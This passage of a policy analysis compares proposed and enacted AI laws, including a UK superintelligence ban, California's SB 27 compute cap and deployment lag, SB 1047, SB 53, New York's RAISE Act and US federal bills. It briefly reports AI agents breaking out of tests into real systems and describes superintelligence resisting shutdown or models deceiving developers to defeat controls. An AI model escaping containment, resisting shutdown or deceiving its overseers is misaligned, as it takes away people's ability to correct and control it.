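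A more careful laboratory would be less likely to be convicted, but still could be. If it had filtered the data and the model had improved anyway, the presumption of risk would still apply. The prosecution would then have to prove that the laboratory hadn't properly considered the risk, or that a reasonable laboratory would have stopped. The draft doesn't make compliance with the precautions a defence. Adding one would give companies a stronger reason to comply, but it should exclude a company that knew the precautions weren't working.

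Next, the laboratory lets the model do research overnight. The model chooses experiments, trains new versions of itself and keeps the best ones, and the staff read the results in the morning. This is automated AI research, which is an offence under clause 14 and also counts as facilitating superintelligence under clause 7. The laboratory could have stayed within the law by having someone approve the plan before each stage.

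Finally, the laboratory puts the model on sale. This is not an offence, because clause 9 covers only superintelligence itself. The Home Secretary could still stop the sale with an emergency direction if the model's hacking skill posed a material risk to national security.

All this depends on the regulations, which ministers have no deadline to make. Until ministers made them, the laboratory would commit an offence only if prosecutors could prove a substantial risk of superintelligence without the presumption.

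### Who pays, and what gets destroyed

The maximum fine for this laboratory is £50 million, which is 10% of its turnover. The £18 million maximum applies only to organisations with a turnover below £180 million, including start-ups that have raised a lot of money but have no sales. The Online Safety Act 2023 also uses the £18 million and 10% figures.

If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover:

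£500 million ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ £68,000 a day

At that rate, another £50 million in fines would take two years to build up, and a rich laboratory might pay rather than comply. But clause 10 treats a continuing offender as committing the offence again each day, so a prosecutor could argue for a new £50 million maximum every day. The drafters need to choose between these two readings, since the second allows daily fines over 700 times as large.

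Forfeiture is harder to treat as a business cost. After a conviction, the court must confiscate the relevant weights, data, code, documents and hardware, then order their destruction unless investigators need them. This applies even to hardware that belongs to an innocent cloud company. British forfeiture laws often give the owner a right to be heard first, but the draft doesn't. However, the clause covers only items used in or produced by the development of "an ASI system", so the laboratory in the example could argue that its model was never part of one and should be exempt.

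The life sentence is a maximum, and judges would have to consider the offender's role, seniority, precautions and cooperation. It exceeds the 20 years that Sanders and Casar propose in the United States, but matches the British maximum for making chemical weapons.

Clause 22 extends liability to any individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for someone else's offence or who takes part in the activities behind it. The individual can avoid liability only by showing that they did not intend the offence, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps. An engineer who warned a manager about a missing filter and then kept working would fail the second test, because the warning shows that the engineer knew. The drafters should protect people who object, since laboratories need engineers who will speak up.

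The ban also binds the Crown, so the AI Security Institute and the armed forces would have to obey it. This closes the gap for government laboratories that the illustrative pause clause had to address. British acts that bind the Crown usually add that its employees can be prosecuted but the Crown itself can't, while the draft has no provision on this.

Ministers could also act without a conviction. They could issue a suspension notice ordering a company to stop an activity if the Home Secretary reasonably believed that the company was breaking the act, or was likely to, and that continuing created a material risk. The notice must specify a period, but the draft sets no maximum, so it could last ten years. Emergency directions, by contrast, need renewing every six months. A company could challenge either only through ordinary judicial review, where the court examines whether the minister acted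 lawfully and usually not whether the decision was right.

The draft lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority, which could be the AI Security Institute. Sobel may prefer a different arrangement. Six days after he introduced the bill, a parliamentary committee he chairs called for a single AI regulator, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

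### Wrong numbers in the right places

Although Greenberg is an experienced parliamentary lawyer, the draft contains several faulty cross-references. These mistakes are easy to make because adding or deleting a subsection renumbers the ones after it, which makes any hand-typed references to them wrong.

| Clause | Refers to | Should refer to | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6(3) and 6(5) | Their own subsections | 6(2) and 6(4) | Parliament might get no vote on new accelerants |
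| 18 | 14(1) | 14, which has no subsections | Probably none |
| 20 | 13(7) | 13(9) | No penalty for ignoring precautions |
| 25(2) | 12(9) | 12(10) | Some suppliers escape routine inspection |
| 34(3) | 36 | 35 | Probably none |

British courts can correct an obvious slip in a statute, but they are more reluctant when the correction would expose somebody to punishment. The mistake in clause 20 is therefore the most serious. The mistake in clause 25 matters mainly for suppliers that the Home Secretary hasn't designated. Their only duty is to report suspicions under 12(10), so leaving out the reference to 12(10) would exempt them from inspection unless the government already suspected an offence.

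One word in clause 24 could leave whistle-blowers open to prosecution. The clause requires a scheme that gives them immunity from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, which covers enforcement. The offences of developing superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, the clause would protect a researcher who reported an illegal project from a charge of obstructing an inspector, but not from a life sentence for having worked on the project. Changing "Part" to "Act" would fix this. The act would also start three months after Royal Assent, while ministers would have six months to create the scheme, so the scheme could arrive three months after the offences take effect.

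It is unclear whether anyone corrected these errors before September. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes from the introduced bill has "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", so someone may have revised the wording. But press reports on the September bill don't cover its cross-references.

### The security argument and the government's refusal

Sobel argued for the bill mainly on grounds of national security. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize control of critical infrastructure. Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, makes a similar case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He writes that a superintelligent system, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being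 shut down. He adds that the AI Security Institute can't protect the country because it can test companies' models only if they agree.

British officials share some of this concern. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* quotes a peer who cited the head of MI5 on future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". But one can accept the danger and still doubt that a ban is the answer. The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of tests and reached real systems (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). If he is right, the incidents are evidence that containment was careless, not that it is impossible. Supporters of a ban can reply that the agents were much weaker than a superintelligence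 would be. Narayan himself warned of a significant risk if AI's capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling it.

The government refused to support the bill because it was not the "right approach", though Figueiredo reports that the government was exploring narrower national security measures. It prefers to have existing regulators deal with most AI at the point of use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written question and answer in the House of Lords (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026). This works well for a medical chatbot, which a health regulator can examine, but badly for the danger Sobel describes, because an AI could escape during training, before anyone has put it to use. All the incidents in Narayan's statement happened in testing or development.

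Ministers did not rule out other laws. Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A week later the AI minister called for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

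### Would the work just move abroad?

The hardest objection is that a British ban would send the work to other countries. Ministers had used this argument against the kill switch, and it is stronger against the ban. Under clause 38, activities wholly outside the UK are not an offence. Britain's chemical weapons law, by contrast, also covers British citizens and companies that act abroad.

The clause does cover some projects that are partly based abroad, because an activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work happens in the UK. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it could not avoid the law just by using a data centre in Texas while its London researchers designed the model and ran the training. But it could move the researchers too. Britain would then lose the jobs and the tax, and the same team would keep building the same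 system. The system could still threaten Britain from Texas, so clause 34 requires the government to plan for a superintelligence built abroad.

Browne replies that Britain should ban superintelligence at home first and then build a coalition of countries to ban it everywhere. The draft would give ministers a legal duty to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold a ministerial meeting on it every six months and publish their negotiating aims. A court could probably hold ministers to that duty, but it could not make other governments agree to a ban.

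Supporters of a ban cite the 14-day limit on embryo research as a precedent. In the 1980s a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos for more than 14 days after fertilisation, although nobody could yet keep an embryo alive that long in the laboratory. Britain made the limit law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records a peer citing the example in a debate on superintelligence. It shows that one country can set a limit before the technology exists and that others may follow. But inspectors can count the days since fertilisation, and there is no comparable way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence. Embryo researchers were also not competing for anything like the money and military power that AI promises.

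More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 11 September, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Sobel had suggested in July that Britain use the presidency this way. On 30 November Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda and warned that AI that improves itself without human direction could bring a "dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists what he wants in a "Manchester Compact": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. He did not propose a ban. Negotiating this compact would probably not satisfy clause 32 of Sobel's bill, which would require ministers to seek an agreement whose principal purpose is to prohibit superintelligence worldwide.

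## How is a slowdown written?

Under Sobel's bill, a company could commit a crime by training a model much better at hacking than its predecessor. California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would let the company train that model and sell it immediately. But the company would have to wait before using the model for AI research, and could use only a limited share of its computing power for research.

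California State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta unveiled SB 27 on 7 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain its text in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They support the bill and have advised one of its outside sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so their criticisms are mostly that the bill is too weak.

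### What the bill sets and what it leaves blank

| Rule | Already in the text | Still blank |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | A developer that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and has trained a model above 10^25 FLOP | |
| Research compute cap | Starts 1 April 2027 | The maximum percentage |
| Deployment lag | Starts 1 April 2027 | The length of the wait |
| Further limits by the state's emergency office | Possible from July 2027 | |
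| Independent checks of company reports | Start 1 October 2028 | |
| Fines | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The share of revenue |

The $1 billion includes both computing and staff pay, so most universities and start-ups would fall well below it.

How strict the bill would be depends largely on the numbers left blank. A cap of 55% would hardly affect a company that uses 60% of its computing power for research, while a cap of 5% would come close to a pause. Leaving them open gives the sponsors room to negotiate, but means nobody can yet estimate what the bill would cost.

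### The deployment lag

The wait begins when the developer last changes a model's weights. During the wait, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, and run it for safety and security work. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models.

If the legislature sets the delay at 90 days and a developer last changes a model's weights on 1 June, the developer may sell the model immediately but may not use it for research until 30 August. Its researchers have to work with older models until then.

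If the developer retrains the model on 15 July to fix a security flaw, the wait starts again and ends on 13 October. This gives the developer a reason to delay the fix or keep an unrepaired copy for its own researchers. An exception for safety fixes, like the one in the illustrative pause clause, would help.

How much the lag slows research depends on how fast models improve. If their usefulness for research doubles every six months, a three-month-old model is about 70% as useful as the newest one. If it doubles every month, the older model is only an eighth as useful. The lag would therefore slow research most when AI was improving fastest, which is when its supporters most want a slowdown.

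### The research compute cap

The cap would work sooner. It limits the percentage of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power for research, the cap is 30%, and the company's total computing power triples every year. Its research compute halves on the first day, then grows with the total. It regains its old level after *t* years, when:

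0.30 × 3^t = 0.60

t = log 2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months

Without the cap, the company would have twice as much research compute by then. The cap therefore keeps it about seven and a half months behind where it would have been, but that gap never widens. To keep slowing the company down, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage.

A percentage limit on research also affects companies very differently. Under a 30% limit, a laboratory that has few customers and uses 90% of its computing power for research would have to cut that research by two-thirds. A company that already uses 70% for customers would not have to cut anything. The laboratory could also comply by buying more chips and using them to serve paying customers, which would slow its research less but add to the total stock of chips.

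Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon likes other parts of the bill but worries about fractional caps. An absolute limit, such as a maximum number of operations per month, would remove the incentive to buy chips for customers. But it would become outdated, as fixed compute thresholds do, and legislators would have to decide how much research is acceptable, not just what share.

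### The emergency office and the April deadline

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response, could add to these limits from July 2027. It could restrict the rate of AI progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing power for safety work. Mowshowitz thinks the new restrictions could include absolute limits on how capable models may become.

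A broad power to set new limits would let the state respond quickly if companies found a way round the cap. It would also make the law much harder to predict, and the office would need to hire experts in frontier research within months. The drafters could require published reasons and an expiry date for each new limit, as with other emergency powers.

The April start may be even harder to achieve. The session begins in earnest on 4 January (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), which leaves less than three months before April. A new California law normally takes effect on the following 1 January. To take effect sooner, the bill would need an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

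Even April could be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right. One of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will match the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. Legislators who find these dates too early could reasonably prefer a later start and a better-tested rule. The drafters could also require the reports from April and apply the limits once the office is ready to check them.

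### Fixing the gaps

Under the bill, developers covered by the cap would publish "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do, how they divide their computing power, and how much surveyed employees think AI speeds up their work. The survey matters because research can accelerate without any new chips. But the bill does not require independent verification of the reports until 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator has no power to audit companies before then, so a company could break the cap in that period with little risk of being caught.

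One sentence would fix most of this: "From 1 April 2027, the Office of Emergency Services may inspect a very large frontier developer's data centres and its records of computing use." The office may not have enough qualified inspectors by then, but it would have only a few companies to visit and could begin with the largest data centres.

#### Small models

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. A company could train a new model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and use it for research the next day. Training methods improve so quickly that this small model may be better than older, larger models whose waiting period has ended. The company would lose very little by obeying the lag. If it could do most of its research with small models, it might also avoid much of the cap's effect.

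They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it could cause trouble, because laboratories use small models for routine jobs such as filtering spam out of training data. The lag could instead apply to "any model, whatever its training compute, that performs better at AI research than every model that has completed the waiting period". The office would have to choose a test of research ability, but an old spam filter would clearly be exempt.

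The $1 billion test has a similar weakness because it counts only research spending on models above 10^25 FLOP. A company that moved enough of its research to smaller models could drop below $1 billion and escape both limits. The definition should count "all spending on general-purpose AI research, whatever the size of the model".

#### Counting operations favourably

The cap counts operations, and each developer may choose how to measure them. Suppose a company divides its chips equally between research and customers. It runs the customers' models with less precise arithmetic, which lets each chip do twice as many operations per second. If the company counts every operation equally, research makes up one-third of the total, although it uses half the chips:

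1 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 33%

Companies with several kinds of chip have more such choices, so the rule is also unfair to those with only one. The bill could require every developer to measure "chip-hours, weighted by a performance table that the Office of Emergency Services publishes". In the example, that would put research at 50% if the chips were identical. The office would have to add new chips to the table as manufacturers released them.

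#### Research by outsiders

Customers can use a new model as soon as the developer starts selling it. On 2 June, a start-up could therefore use the model from the first example to find a better training method. The start-up would not have to wait, and its computing power would not count towards the developer's cap. The developer could then buy the start-up in July.

Two rules would close most of this gap. One would treat research as the developer's own "if the developer pays for it, directs it or acquires its results". The other would forbid the developer to use "results that anyone obtained with its model during the waiting period". The second rule should apply only when the developer knew or had good reason to suspect that a result was obtained this way. It couldn't always know how an outside researcher had reached a published result, and without this limit its staff might have to stop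 reading new papers.

#### Vague uses and weak fines

Safety work is often hard to tell from other research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. So during the wait, a company could put much of its ordinary research under the safety exception. Lifland and colleagues also find the definition of the lag somewhat vague. The bill could list the forbidden uses, such as "writing training code, choosing or running experiments, producing training data, and grading another model's answers". It could then allow these uses for safety work only if the company kept the results out of more capable models until the wait ended.

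The fines depend heavily on the missing percentage. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $365 million for a year-long violation at $1 million a day, less than 1% of its revenue. If the legislature set the percentage at 0.1%, the maximum would be $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to stop. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a future attorney general who disliked it could decline to bring cases. The bill has no criminal penalties.

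### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a similar wait a week before Becker introduced SB 27. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments by the companies;
- outside testing and audits;
- evaluators who work inside the laboratories;
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI;
- a link between how capable models may become and how good their safeguards are.

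Amodei suggests a speed limit under which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Under SB 27, any change to the weights starts the waiting period, and an inspector could check the date in the company's files. Amodei's version would exempt minor fixes, but someone would have to decide what "significantly" means. A company could also release five small upgrades, each too modest to trigger the wait, and end up with a much better model. A drafter who prefers Amodei's approach should measure each upgrade against the last model that completed the wait, so that small upgrades are counted together.

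The outline does not cap the compute used for research. Lifland prefers such a cap to blocking models whose capabilities exceed their safeguards, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle disputes about which models are safe enough. Regulators could count chips more easily than judge a safety argument, although the difficulty of counting operations shows that counting chips can lead to disputes too.

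Anthropic has begun a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that 14-day waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. The training delay has less effect because the company's research continues during it. Postponing the biggest training runs may therefore not be enough for campaigners who want to slow AI.

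Amodei's longer wait would also gain less time than it might seem. He had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The delay is longer than the wait itself, presumably because slower research also holds back later models, but it is still only about four months because researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27, with both the cap and the lag, might "quite optimistically" gain about a year. These estimates all come from the same group's modelling, so their broad agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

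Amodei opposes a pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because an American slowdown of even a few years would last longer than the country's lead over China. If that is correct, a domestic limit on the pace of AI development can help while diplomats negotiate but can't replace an agreement.

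### The employees' letter and AB 1

In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed a less specific request. "Pacing the Frontier", their open letter, urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is useful to a drafter mainly because any cap or wait will need such tools, for instance a reliable way to measure how a data centre divides its work. It doesn't settle how much research to allow or who should decide.

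AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would do more to check companies' work than to slow it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on the same day as SB 27. It would place evaluators inside the laboratories and, according to Mowshowitz, add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. It also has a section on emergency shutdown.

The two bills could work well together if AB 1's evaluators were allowed to inspect computing records, because they could then check compliance with SB 27's cap long before October 2028. The drafters would have to add that permission to one of the bills and decide whether evaluators must report suspected violations to the attorney general. Mowshowitz is more confident about AB 1 than SB 27, and expects AB 1 to pass in roughly its present form once the drafters fix its technical problems.

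### Would it protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that audits and similar duties are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks thinks such rules can't work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he also objects to setting the threshold at about one-hundredth of the leading models' compute.

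The cost argument has some merit. A 10^25 FLOP training run takes about 7 million chip-hours on the hardware in the earlier data centre example. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. If the start-up had to pay for the same audits as Google, the audits might cost a significant fraction of that amount.

This objection is much weaker against SB 27, because neither limit applies until a company spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. A start-up below that line could keep using the newest models for research while its largest rivals waited. Mowshowitz likewise argues that both California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. Amodei's plan would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. VandeHei and Allen mention a different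 reply, Newsom's point about SB 1047 that small models can be dangerous too. That is a reason to regulate small models, but anyone who gives it concedes that small companies would bear some of the burden.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval system, to discipline AI companies. Amodei wants both liability and an approval system. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let states go further if the Constitution allows it.

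One can also distrust the companies without opposing regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. He doubts that the industry should police itself. SB 27 partly addresses this concern, since legislators would set the cap and the wait, and a state office could tighten the rules. The companies can still lobby over the percentages the bill leaves blank, and they know far better than the legislators how each percentage would affect them. The legislature could reduce that advantage by requiring developers to report their current research shares before it chose a cap.

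## How are safety duties and licences written?

SB 27 would limit the pace of research, while most American texts on frontier AI would regulate how carefully companies work without limiting their speed. A drafter can require a licence in advance or impose a duty that a court or regulator usually enforces afterwards. The Center for AI Policy proposed licences in 2024, and California legislators voted the same year to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The laws that governors have since signed in California and New York contain neither rule. Their main requirement before a model's release is that the developer publish a report.

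### Four tiers and four permits

The first version of the Center for AI Policy's model bill, announced in April 2024, would have created a federal agency to sort AI systems into four tiers. Mowshowitz went through the text clause by clause:

- Low concern: less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run, with no duties.
- Medium concern: 10^24 FLOP or more. The developer registers its training plan, tests the system monthly, and stops training if it scores 80% on any of several listed benchmarks.
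- High concern: a dangerous capability, or abilities at or near the frontier. The developer needs permits.
- Extremely high concern: left for the agency to define within 12 months.

With the hardware and prices used earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so even a small start-up might have had to register. Mowshowitz thought the threshold should have been higher.

A high-concern system would have needed separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment, and any substantial change would have required a new application. Mowshowitz understood why each stage deserved its own check but worried about how often companies would have to apply in normal business. Developers of systems such as weather forecasters and fraud detectors could have used a form of under two pages. The examples also included image generators, and Mowshowitz argued that access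 to the short form should depend on what a system can do, not on its developer's intended use.

Panels of three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill called AI Judges, would have scored each application within 60 days. They would have considered the applicant's safety plan, insurance, reputation, and skill at forecasting capabilities. The bill left the passing standard to the agency, so a company could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training and then failed to get a deployment permit for reasons it could not have predicted. Mowshowitz wanted more fixed requirements, and warned that officials could use reputation to favour insiders. But he accepted that a determined company can satisfy any fixed list while ignoring its purpose, which is the main reason for giving officials discretion.

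A refused applicant could have appealed to a board and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards. Criminal defendants get several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but he argues that in licensing the worse mistake is approving a dangerous model.

The criminal clauses had a clearer fault, in that they gave a company that expected to be refused a permit a reason not to apply. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would have been a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, while training one without ever applying would have been a misdemeanour, with a year at most. The drafters could have fixed this by punishing anyone who knowingly trained a high-concern system without a permit, whether or not they had applied.

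Other clauses made developers strictly liable for harm, and let the president seize weights or halt frontier work for up to a year in an emergency. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, called the bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read. He pointed to a clause that would have let the agency reissue a rule Congress had rejected after changing a single threshold by 20%. If Congress had struck down a limit of 10^24 FLOP, for example, the agency could have reissued it at 1.2 × 10^24. Mowshowitz, who otherwise found the bill serious and thoughtful, agreed that this clause should be removed.

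The 2025 version kept the hardware monitoring, liability rules, dedicated office and emergency powers, but the Center for AI Policy now described permits "based on independent private audits". The government would not need to hire as many specialists, but the choice of auditor and who pays for the audits would matter much more.

### California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) would have imposed safety duties on AI developers without requiring a licence. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage,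 and take reasonable care to add safeguards.

The bill then forbade a company to release a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. It also forbade any internal use of such a model beyond training and evaluation, so the company could not have used it as a research assistant.

A developer could be fined only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model right at the 10^26 threshold, which costs about $140 million to train at the earlier prices, the first fine could not exceed $14 million. A company that only skipped its yearly audit faced a court order and perhaps damages, but no fine.

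Wiener changed the bill repeatedly before the final vote. An earlier version had a Frontier Model Division to review developers' yearly certificates, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final bill had a nine-member board instead. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* explains that the standard became reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law, so nobody would have to prove a model safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argues that misreadings of the text influenced the last amendments. Some changes made the bill stricter. A California Assembly analysis describes amendments that would have started outside audits in 2028, but the final text moved the start to 2026.

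### What two governors signed

After Newsom's veto, Wiener rebuilt his proposal around a report by experts the governor had convened. The report stressed transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, in September 2025.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a ban on release much like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect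 on 1 January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Same as SB 53 |
| Duty before release | Test, add safeguards, withhold if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report no later than release | Add safeguards, withhold if the risk is unreasonable | Same as SB 53 |
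| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | None |
| Shutdown duty | Able to stop training and all copies it controls | None | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistle-blowers | All employees, some contractors and advisers | Staff who handle safety risks | No special protection | No special protection |
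| Backers | Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Wiener; Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project | Senator Andrew Gounardes, Assemblymember Alex Bores | The same legislators, after talks with Hochul |

The three organisations behind SB 53 appear under "Source" at the top of a floor analysis from the California Legislature (2025).

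New York's amendments to the RAISE Act took much of their wording from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two laws' requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical. Some changes strengthened the act. The version passed in June covered harms to at least 100 people, according to the National Law Review, while the amended version covers harms to more than 50. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the legislature also dropped a requirement that the harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. A new state office can write detailed rules, a power that California's law mostly does not grant.

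SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires smaller frontier developers to publish reports and disclose incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to a "large frontier developer". A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model above the threshold could ignore its duties without risking a fine under that clause.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. Theft of the weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and loss of control counts only if it causes the same harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably be reportable only if the models had deceived their developer to defeat its controls and had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered any theft or escape of the weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

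### A test that nobody can fail

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory. The Department of Energy would run classified tests that imitate skilled attackers. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not lawfully deploy its model and would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

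This resembles a licence, except that the model doesn't have to pass the tests. A developer that cooperates may release its model even if the tests show that it can help build a biological weapon. The results would go into a report to the developer and a yearly plan for Congress. The plan must include options as drastic as nationalisation. The bill is designed to gather evidence for a later law, which is a reasonable aim, but an official who found an urgent danger would need some other power to act on it.

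S. 2938 gives the department 90 days to set up the programme, but the duty to take part applies from enactment. Read literally, the bill would bar everyone from deploying an advanced system until the programme opened. The programme also ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, while the ban on deployment without taking part has no end date. A court would probably refuse to punish companies for failing to join a programme that didn't exist. The drafters could avoid both problems by starting the duty when the programme opens and applying the sunset clause to the whole act.

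### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan's discussion draft of June 2026 borrowed from state legislation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds parts of its transparency section "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53. Three of the draft's 45 sections set the main rules for frontier developers: section 111 on safety frameworks and reports, section 112 on audits, and section 113 on whistle-blowers.

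The draft's audit requirements went well beyond California's law. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have hired an "independent verification organization", licensed by the federal government, to examine them twice a year. The auditors would have judged both whether a company followed its own rules and whether its precautions were adequate. Bullock, a legal researcher, explains why the licence matters by comparing the draft to an Illinois law that also requires audits. In Illinois the AI company picks and pays its auditor under vague standards, so auditors will tend to compete by being lenient. A federal regulator could set rules on conflicts of interest and take away a lax auditor's licence.

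But Bullock also found that the draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate. The company could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor, but might be free to ignore the auditor's advice. The draft protected whistle-blowers only when they reported breaches of federal law, so it would do little for an employee who saw a lawful project becoming dangerous.

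#### The bar on state laws

In return, for three years, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still have enforced laws of general application and laws on what happens after deployment.

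The argument was over how broadly to read "specifically regulating". On the narrow reading, the clause would preempt a state law only if the law's text is aimed at development, which would mainly affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thought courts would look at what a law does in practice. Idaho's law on conversational AI, for example, addresses companies that operate chatbots, but if they could comply only by retraining the model, a court might find that the law regulates development. He also expected the clause to preempt a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material and, more importantly, frontier laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

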